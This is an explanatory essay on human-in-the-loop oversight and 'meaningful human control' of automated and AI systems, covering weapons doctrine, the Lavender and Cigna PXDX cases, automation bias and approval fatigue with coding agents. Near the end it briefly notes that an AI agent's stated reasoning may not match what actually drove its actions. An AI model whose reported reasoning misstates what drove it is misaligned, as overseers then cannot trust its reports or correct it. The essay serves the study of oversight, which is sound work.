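# Meaningful human control and the limits of a human in the loop

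## What "human in the loop" means and where the demand for meaningful control came from

A human in the loop is a person whose approval an automated system needs before its decision takes effect. The phrase began in control engineering. Governments, armed forces and companies now use it to promise that a person will have the last word when artificial intelligence picks out a bombing target or recommends refusing an insurance claim. Campaigners in the debate on autonomous weapons later coined "meaningful human control" because they thought a person could approve every decision and still control very little. It means control good enough to guide what a system does and to make some person responsible for it, though people disagree about what that takes.

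### One strike, three arrangements

In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described a mission in which an unmanned aircraft patrols an area, looks for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. That supervisor is in the loop. If the aircraft instead picked the target and began the attack by itself, while the supervisor watched on a screen and could cancel it, the supervisor would be on the loop. If nobody were watching, the human would be out of the loop. When a supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead if they are on the loop but not if they are in it.

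*Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, quotes the ministry's note as calling it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry added that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into the same three groups, but treated a human on the loop as in effect out of the loop if the supervision was very limited. One of its examples, South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, shows that a weapon's group can depend on its setting. The robot being tested at the border with North Korea could not fire without a human command, but it also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. The US military's 2012 directive has a separate name for weapons with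 a human on the loop ("human-supervised") but still counts them as autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. Being consulted isn't enough. A person on the loop is outside the process, which runs without them, but they can correct the system, the person in the loop, the surrounding organisation or the final decision. Being in the loop depends on whether the person's contribution is causally necessary, not on its quality, so an employee who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it satisfies the definition.

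*Metis AI* (2026) criticizes giving an employee that kind of role, and uses "constitutive" in almost the opposite sense. It argues that in the usual human-in-the-loop design, the AI does the substantive work and the human merely reviews it. It calls human involvement constitutive only when the person performs the task and the AI provides analytical support. It describes a human who merely reviews as a "warm body in the loop", a phrase from a 2025 critique by Schwemer and Koivisto. The two papers disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because a click can be causally necessary even if all the judging happened before it.

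Software developers now use the three terms for AI agents that write and run code. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) looked at a public collection of agent loops and found human approval in 36 percent of them. Approval was concentrated on actions that are destructive, touch a live system, involve money or reach outside the project. The same agent can therefore have a human in the loop when it deletes a database but not when it renames a variable.

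### The engineers' loop

In control engineering, a loop is a cycle in which each action affects the next measurement. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a goal and issues an instruction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures again. For example, a remote-controlled arm removing a nut from a bolt on the seabed turns the nut and then pulls. If the sensor reads strong resistance, the nut is still on the thread, and the controller instructs the arm to turn it again. If the resistance is gone, the job is done.

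The human in a control loop was originally its controller. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces this idea to the 1940s, when engineers in Britain and the United States modelled the human operator of tanks and aircraft with the same kinds of equations they used for the machinery. They treated the operator as a component needed to close the loop. By the 1960s these models could predict an operator's responses with 95 percent accuracy.

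Then computers took over the inner circuit. The machine sensed and acted by itself, at least for short periods. A person set its goals and constraints, typically as "if this, then that" rules, watched it work and took over when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this supervisory control. In 1978 he and two colleagues published a diagram of it, which shows a sensor-actuator circuit that can run without a human but that a person can also monitor, operate or reprogram. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) redraws part of that diagram and labels it a real "human in the loop" system. But the engineering concept behind the phrase never required a person to approve each action, so in today's terms Sheridan's supervisor is mostly on the loop.

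### The charge of humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor stopped fitting when people applied it to decisions instead of robots. To engineers, a loop is a path that returns to where it began, with information flowing in from the sensors and instructions flowing back to the actuators. A decision system has no such path, because its information comes from many places and nobody routinely expects the outcome to be sent back to each of them.

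For example, an insurer's software reads a hospital invoice, the policy and the customer's past claims, and recommends refusing the claim. An employee confirms the refusal, and the insurer sends the customer a letter. The employee performs one step in a linear sequence, although the phrase "in the loop" suggests a circuit that they steer.

The everyday meaning of the phrase adds to the problem. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" wants information and normally isn't expected to act on it, whereas a person in a control loop is expected to act by default. A company can therefore describe someone who only receives information in words that suggest they control the system. Wilson and colleagues call this mention of a human to put a system in the best possible light "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They also see a legal incentive for it, since some rules on automated decisions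 don't apply when a person takes part in the decision.

They also dispute that adding a person makes decisions better. Their main evidence is a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in creative ones. It also fell where the AI alone was better than the human. These results weaken the case for human review as a guard against error. They have less bearing on accountability, which a person might secure even if decisions become somewhat less accurate.

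Wilson and colleagues accept the loop metaphor for one class of systems, those that use interactive machine learning. In these systems, a person corrects the model's outputs, the corrections change the model, and the changed model produces new outputs for the person to correct. But the purpose of this loop is to improve the model rather than to oversee its decisions, and Wilson and colleagues consider such systems far from ready for decisions with serious consequences.

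The complaint about the missing return path fits the insurer well but fits weapons badly. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, performs its own "kill assessment" after firing, according to the Navy description that Human Rights Watch quotes. That assessment provides the return path. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error and tries again is also in a loop. The exact definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* requires no loop, only a gate that stays shut until someone opens it. Renaming the arrangement would not change how much power the insurer's employee has.

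The humanwashing charge is therefore the stronger half of the paper. It depends on how often people in these jobs override the machine, what they can see, and whether their intervention changes anything. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys and fieldwork to find out. In the meantime, they suggest asking of any "human in the loop" whether the system is learning or deciding, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has shown that the person has that effect.

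Some writers keep the metaphor but broaden it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to a system's requirements, design, development, deployment, use and governance. This captures important decisions that a reviewer at the end of the process never sees. But every machine has had human designers, so on the widest reading, promising a human in the loop rules out no machine.

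### Why campaigners added "meaningful"

The British government's promise about weapons had much the same weakness. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the commitment but compared it with the 2011 doctrine note, also official policy, under which an aircraft might lawfully attack without human authorisation. In its paper, Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the first use of the phrase. Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), a press release of 23 April, announced the paper and the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition.

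Two months later the government explained itself further. In a Commons debate that Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces, a minister conceded that some defensive systems could operate automatically but said there was "always a person involved in setting the parameters". Article 36 had already rejected that as a standard. Nobody imagines an autonomous weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so a test of that kind would let every weapon through. The group asked for three things instead:

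- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reason for choosing a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- A human starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The phrase "individual attacks" matters because the law of war requires a commander to judge whether each attack is lawful, and one attack may include several targets. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as an attack. If a machine's operations across a whole region were treated as one attack, a single human judgment at the start would cover everything that followed.

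The same paper bases the case for the phrase on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without clear awareness of what they are doing, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantial. "Meaningful" refers to that threshold but does not define it. Article 36 admitted this, and replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states worked out the content. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is more general and suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure.

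This argument is modest. The first premise is only that an opinion is widespread, and a defender of autonomous weapons could say that opinion is mistaken. The second includes a clear case of failure but no case of success. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) gave a sharper example of failure, in which someone sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on. They agreed that this person's control is far from meaningful. They also warned that without a definition the phrase risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that any definition had to fit weapons already used without controversy. For example, a fighter pilot may rely entirely on sensors and computers to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and still be in control, because the pilot uses that information to judge whether to fire.

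The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was vague. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, attributes states' interest in it to its "constructive ambiguity". Heather Roff, who developed the concept with Article 36's Richard Moyes, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reported that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so that it was no longer clear what the human was supposed to control.

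Civilian uses made it harder to say which decisions a human should control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applied the phrase, first used for weapons, to self-driving cars. Under its theory, a system must respond to human moral reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a responsible person. Others have applied the phrase to surgical robots. In public administration and business, Wilson and colleagues note, the UK's data protection regulator insists that human input into computer-supported decisions be "meaningful". None of these fields has a ready-made unit of decision like the attack in warfare. A car adjusts its steering continuously, for example, and it is far from obvious which of those adjustments is the decision a human should control.

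### Presence without control, and loops too fast for presence

Critics of the human in the loop tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a person can be present without controlling anything. The light-bulb operator, for example, has a working button but no information that would give them a reason not to press it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone may be able to influence part of a process but not the morally important part, or may lack the psychological capacity to respond in the circumstances. These are all defects in the person's position, which an organisation could, at least in principle, fix with better information, training, time or authority.

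The other claim is that in some loops no person, however well prepared, could approve each decision, because the decision window is too short. The decision window is the time between when a decision can first be considered and when it must take effect. Human Rights Watch reports that Germany's Mantis system, built to protect military bases from incoming projectiles, can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. It also cites the military analyst Peter Singer, who put the time for overriding a similar American gun at half a second. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive systems for attacks that may come too fast for an adequate human response. People set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and can switch it off, but they need not approve each shot.

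Either claim can be true without the other. An insurance reviewer with a week for each file may still approve the software's recommendations without checking them. A missile-defence crew may be expert, alert and well informed and still have no time to approve a single interception. Evidence that reviewers defer to software therefore does not show that review is impossible, and insurers cannot justify careless review by pointing to weapons that act too fast for human approval.

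How a system's speed affects human control depends on whether decisions made beforehand count as control. Roff thinks they do, because meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules that humans create and never required a human to pull the trigger. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Roff wrote with Moyes in 2016, even allows that a timely intervention might have to come within picoseconds and that another system could make it. Someone who thinks control requires a human to judge each target at the time of the attack will say that such a system is not under human control at all.

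## When a person's presence is only nominal

Horowitz and Scharre describe an operator who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. The operator is in the loop because nothing fires until they press the button. Their presence is only nominal, though, because they have a formal role in the decision but no good basis for changing it. Improving their position one step at a time can show what they lack.

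Suppose an operator fires a weapon by pressing a button, and a light bulb comes on an hour before the shot is due. The hour's warning is useless because the operator doesn't know where the weapon is pointing. A screen showing the target and the intelligence about it helps only if the operator can interpret the intelligence and knows what the weapon will do. An operator who understands all this and sees a school bus also needs permission not to press the button. Even that permission makes no difference if a colleague in the next room has an identical button and always presses it.

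### Five conditions

The repairs amount to a test with five conditions:

- The person has enough time for the judgment that the decision calls for.
- They have information that could reveal a mistake by the machine.
- They are competent to interpret that information.
- They have the authority to refuse, and nobody penalises them for refusing in good faith.
- They have a real alternative, so that refusing changes what happens.

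If a person lacks any one of these, their presence is normally only nominal. A quick way to apply the test is to ask whether they could notice a serious mistake by the machine and then prevent the harm.

How much time and information a person needs depends on the decision. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of soldiers who enter a room and have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. Those soldiers can still be in control, because they have trained for that judgment and their commanders have already made many of the other decisions. Lawyers, staff and commanders may also approve a fixed target before a pilot takes off to bomb it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on military robots, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre therefore rejected this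 standard, pointing out that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. They ask instead that each person know enough to judge whether their own action is lawful.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) quotes European data protection guidance from 2018, under which a reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

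The condition about alternatives comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. According to the paper, an effective overseer needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The test for nominal presence leaves out intentions, because a lazy or malicious reviewer can still hold a position with ample power. A person who passes the test is therefore able to control the decision, but may not actually do so.

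The part of the test about penalties is the most debatable. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and by that standard a reviewer who would lose their job for refusing still has a choice. A penalty makes control unlikely rather than impossible, but it belongs in the test because organisations set penalties and can predict their effect. Even a mild penalty might matter, since Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they expect to have trouble explaining themselves.

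There is some evidence that people notice when they have no real alternative. *Don't blame me*, a 2026 study of human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The study measured participants' perceptions, and doesn't establish that a choice would have made them better at preventing crashes. But if an organisation puts someone in this position so that a human will be responsible, that person may not feel responsible.

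### Necessary links, overseers and appearances

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Either person's presence can be nominal, as when an employee serving as a gate approves every file unread, or a guard serving as a switch is supposed to watch forty screens at once.

The paper reserves the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so, in order to reduce its risks substantially. Overseeing, on this definition, is always a corrective role. Having to click "approve" for each decision does not make someone an overseer. A well-prepared supervisor who can stop a system may protect people better than a signature on every decision, contrary to the common assumption that having a human "in the loop" is the stronger promise.

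One person can hold both roles, as when a claims handler must approve each decision and also watch for faults in the software. The paper identifies a conflict there, because someone busy making a process work is badly placed to doubt it. It recommends having an independent person look for patterns across many decisions, which may reveal errors that no single file would show. A review done after decisions have taken effect can improve future ones, but it does not by itself help people the system has already harmed.

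Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors use "in the loop" more strictly. For them, a machine does the initial sorting and the human must have some meaningful influence over particular cases, so the employee who approves everything unread isn't in the loop. They treat whether a human *appears* to be in the loop as a separate question. They call a system that seems to involve human judgment but doesn't "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone. The reverse is "faux automation", as when a remote driver steers a delivery robot that seems to steer itself.

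They identify two harms that arise when a person falsely appears to be making a decision. The people affected are confused about what they are dealing with, and so lose a meaningful chance to contest the decision. The public, believing that people make such decisions, also loses the chance to decide whether it wants machines to make them. Many of their examples, such as chatbots, involve no human at all. Nominal presence is harder to expose, because a real, named person did sign.

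### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation which reported that the Israeli army had used a system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point.

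One source in *‘Lavender’* said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target before authorising a bombing. Bella Caledonia (2024), a Scottish opinion site, quotes an officer who reviewed dozens a day and felt they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The officers' lack of information was at least as large a problem as their lack of time. The army reportedly did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked someone. They mostly checked that the target was a man. Yet the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no link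 to any militant group, even if officers spent an hour on it.

These accounts don't suggest that the intelligence officers were unable to assess a file. They also describe a general permission to adopt the machine's lists rather than an order to approve every name, so an officer may well have been free to reject one. On the sources' account, the officers' presence was nominal because they spent so little time and used so little information.

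The Israeli military disputes that account. In a statement quoted in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, wrote that such tools are used only at a very preliminary stage. They wrote that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran said that these reviewers sometimes send targets back.

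If those later checks were real, humans could still have controlled the process even if the officer's 20-second review was nominal, just as a pilot can rely on the people who approved the target. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, doubts that the lawyers could have kept up with the pace of the first week. A former military lawyer named Cox, replying under the article, objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. The sourcing is a weakness. According to The Conversation, there were six sources, all unnamed, and the Guardian's parallel report used the same ones. Fortune could not verify the claims. Elliott notes, however, that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He suggests that the Israeli account describes how the tools were meant to work, while the sources describe how they were actually used in the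 first weeks of the war. That would explain the disagreement, but outsiders cannot confirm it without records of what the target room rejected.

Later criticism has moved away from the individual officer. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". If the reviews were as brief as the sources say, each approval made the campaign look more carefully judged than it was, which is the public harm that Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors describe.

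### Cigna

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The denials came from a system called PXDX. An algorithm compares each claim with Cigna's list of tests and procedures accepted for particular illnesses and flags mismatches. A doctor then signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which at 1.2 seconds each would take about 40 hours.

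Cigna's doctors lacked information as well as time. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and two former doctors said the claims lacked details as basic as the patient's gender. State rules call for a doctor because a doctor can judge whether a test was necessary. Cigna's doctors were competent to do this, but the process did not give them the information they needed, so their training made no difference.

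It's less clear whether Cigna's medical directors could refuse. Every month Cigna sent them a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to go fast, though ProPublica does not report that anyone was punished for opening a file. But the freedom to refuse is of little use to a doctor who has no information that would suggest refusing.

Nick van Terheyden was one of the patients affected. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and decided that it had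 been justified, and Cigna paid.

That outside doctor had the time, the file, the competence and the power to change the result. Cigna's process therefore included a person with real control, but only for patients who persisted. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. The signature on the letter may have discouraged others from appealing, since it made a mismatch on a list look like a doctor's opinion. Van Terheyden, who is a physician himself, became suspicious partly because the wording was so vague.

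Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PXDX cases. The evidence on PXDX is firmer than that on Lavender because it includes internal documents and a named designer.

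Muney also defended the process, saying the list identifies care that Cigna considers unneeded or harmful. On this view, people made the medical judgment when they wrote the list. That judgment may have been sound for most patients, but a list of permitted combinations does not include the details in an individual patient's file, which the outside doctor relied on. Muney also cited cost, saying that reviewing each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. The patients had already received their care, so there was no emergency, and decisions were made in 1.2 seconds because Cigna had chosen not to pay for more time.

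Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued in a federal court in California. They allege, according to The Hospitalist, that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. The complaint repeats the 1.2-second average and some of ProPublica's wording, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

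### Petrov

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that people who call for a human in the loop of nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre in September 1983 when a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as an attack.

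Petrov had only minutes, but he had a narrow question to answer, which was whether the alarm meant an attack or a fault. He also had information beyond the alarm. He later explained that the system showed just five missiles, when he would have expected a real first strike to involve hundreds, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was competent to weigh this evidence because he was an engineer who knew the system was new and had doubts about it. He also had a real alternative, which was to report a malfunction. He controlled only the warning, since his superiors would have made any decision to retaliate.

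Stanislav Petrov did not clearly have the authority to refuse without penalty. His job was to report what the system detected, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log on the night of the 1983 false alarm. Yet his presence was plainly more than nominal. His case suggests that penalties make refusal less likely, whereas a lack of time or information can make it impossible to refuse for a good reason.

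People remember Petrov because he was right, which makes him a poor guide to how officers usually behave. Another officer with the same screens and training would have had as much control as Petrov did, but might have wrongly reported an attack.

### What people do when they can check

The review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone is the broadest evidence on whether people with real influence use it well. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of people or AI alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

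Two tasks in the review illustrate the pattern. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The people sorting birds apparently knew the subject well enough to tell when to trust the AI. The AI's help improved people's judgments of hotel reviews, but they overruled it often enough that the combination did worse than the AI alone.

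The review compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two performs better alone, so a better model can widen the gap between itself and the combination even while the combination improves. Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes therefore doesn't quite follow. But the findings do imply that as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more human reviewers will be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews.

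Outperforming both the person and the system is also a demanding standard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways oversight can be effective: a person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. The meta-analysis tests only for the third. A reviewer could fail that test by overruling many correct answers, yet still catch a few disastrous errors. Whether such a reviewer is worth having depends on how bad those errors are.

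Reviewers may distrust a system that is right. They may also show what psychologists call automation bias, accepting the system's output or missing problems it did not flag, despite other evidence. Sterz and colleagues explain that this bias is hard to remove because, when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for a busy person to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad follows for a while, they fall into "learned carelessness". Better performance may therefore leave a reviewer less ready for the rare case in which the system fails.

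The machine's answer can also shape how a person reads the evidence. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a score predicting that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The score acts as an anchor, and the judge pays more attention to facts that fit it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* describes a slower version of the problem, in which an intensive care clinician has used a warning system for so long that it has shaped what they recognize as danger. They can still overrule the system, but their judgment is no longer fully independent of it. To meet the condition about information, a person therefore needs both access to the file and the ability to read it independently of the machine's answer.

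*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. The user is also supposed to oversee the agent, and keeps getting requests to approve its next action. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reading the agent's stated reasoning may not help, because it doesn't always match what drove the agent's actions.

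The paper's larger claim is that overseeing machines makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less able they are to take over when needed. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could be used to train the next model. If they are right, a reviewer could pass the test for nominal presence in their first week and fail it a year later because they had lost the competence they started with. However, this is a position paper that draws on research about older kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts and some early studies of AI use, rather than on an experiment that followed overseers of agents over time.

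### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that an intelligence error had nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. According to Keating's account of the CNN story, the US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during its war with Iran because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That belief was based on an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

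Too little is known to say that this was automation bias, though Keating thinks it looks like a textbook example. CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI. The software may have invented the cargo and misled the analyst, or the analyst may have misread correct output. It is also not known whether the analyst had other evidence to weigh against the AI's output.

It is also unclear how the error was discovered. If an officer became doubtful and checked, the incident would be evidence that human review can work, though only barely. If the error was found by luck, the incident would be strong evidence against relying on review.

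The incident does raise a problem for people further along the chain. An officer planning the boarding would have received a report from a human analyst, and might have had no reason to treat it as a machine's output. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data comes from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder for anyone to see the source. The officer planning the boarding could have the time, competence and full authority to call off the operation, and still not double-check the report because they didn't know it was a machine's output.

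### Whether training and design can make review real

A defender of human review could accept all of this and reply that it describes badly run review. Employers could train reviewers, design better screens and plant test errors to keep reviewers alert. Some evidence supports this reply. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors, and to research in which people who met system errors during training became better at identifying them later.

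The order of work also seems to matter. If people have to think about a case for a while before making a final decision, the machine's answer influences them less, although they also like the system less. An employer can go further and hide the answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The machine can also propose a set of possible answers instead of one. If the set contains a single answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from such a set than when they worked without one. This method skips human approval in easy cases and saves the reviewer's attention for uncertain ones, so it offers no protection when the machine is confident and wrong.

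Sterz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Green, a critic of policies that rely on human oversight, which found that training reviewers and showing them the system's confidence had inconsistent benefits. The evidence on interfaces is even more preliminary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) used workshops to develop advice for designers, such as making the job satisfying enough that people want to do it well. The advice fits the four requirements that Sterz and colleagues set out, but workshops cannot show how many errors a better interface would help people catch.

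Planted errors can also measure whether reviewers are really checking. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. An insurer could similarly plant claims that ought to be paid among those its doctors review. If the doctors refused all of them, the insurer would know that their sign-off was not a real check, whatever its procedures required. However, an employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. A good score also would not prove that reviewers have the power to act on what they find.

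Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to the organisation as well as to the software, including rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them practice at the underlying work. These measures address a lack of attention or skill, so they would have done little for Cigna's doctors, who already had the skill but needed the patient's file and the time to read it. They would also have done little for the officers reviewing Lavender's targets, if the officers' account is accurate.

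Most of these remedies also make review slower. That costs money, and it is possible only where the decision can wait.

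## Why a person cannot be placed inside some fast loops

Some decisions cannot wait. The gun that protects a ship from missiles may have only a few seconds to fire, which is too little for a sailor to identify the incoming object, check for friendly aircraft and approve the shot. Critics of the human in the loop use such cases to argue as follows:

1. A human in the loop controls a system's decisions only if they judge each one before it takes effect.
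2. Judging a decision takes a minimum amount of time.
3. In some loops, the decision window is shorter than that minimum.
4. A person placed in one of those loops is therefore only nominally present.
5. In some of those loops, slowing the system down until a person could keep up would defeat its purpose.
6. For those loops, people must therefore either do without the system or exercise their judgment somewhere else.

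The conclusions follow from the premises, but the word "some" limits how far they reach.

The philosopher Davidovic (2022) writes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that organisations often want AI because it works faster than people or finds patterns that people can't see, so it makes little sense to expect a person to check each result. She adds that people can still use their judgment when they develop, test or deploy the system.

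### Too little time for one decision

For a person to control a decision, four steps have to fit into the decision window:

time to perceive + time to understand + time to judge + time to act ≤ decision window

A loop has a latency limit if even a well-prepared person doesn't have time to read the screen, decide and act. Hiring more people doesn't help, because each of them still needs the same amount of time to read the screen.

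Human reaction time limits how quickly a person in the loop can respond. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in Technology and Society by the robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot Mary Cummings, puts the delay at about half a second, even for someone paying perfect attention. Cummings gives this delay as the reason air defences such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome are authorised to launch by themselves. Half a second is only enough to see a problem and react, and working out whether the object is really a missile takes longer.

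A rough calculation shows how much longer a sailor might have. The window is the distance the missile travels between detection and the last point at which destroying it still protects the ship, divided by the missile's speed. The calculation assumes that this last point is one kilometre from the ship, since wreckage from a closer hit could still strike it. It uses two missile speeds, 300 metres per second (a little below the speed of sound) and 1,000 metres per second (about three times the speed of sound).

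The detection distance matters just as much. Germany's Mantis guns detect a projectile about three kilometres away, according to Human Rights Watch, and a ship's last line of defence might have a similar distance to work with. A radar 20 metres above the sea could in principle detect a missile flying five metres above the water much sooner, when it comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres away.

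| Missile speed | Distance at detection | Window for one missile | Share for each of four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 3 km | 6.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 1,000 m/s | 3 km | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 28 km | 90 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
| 1,000 m/s | 28 km | 27 seconds | 6.8 seconds |

The last column assumes that one person deals with four missiles arriving together. All the figures overstate the time the person has, because they leave out the time the gun needs to aim and its shells need to reach the missile.

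When a slow missile is three kilometres away, a trained sailor might be able to answer one narrow question, such as whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. With a fast missile at that distance, the sailor has a second and a half left after reaction time. If four fast missiles arrive together, reaction time leaves no time for judgment.

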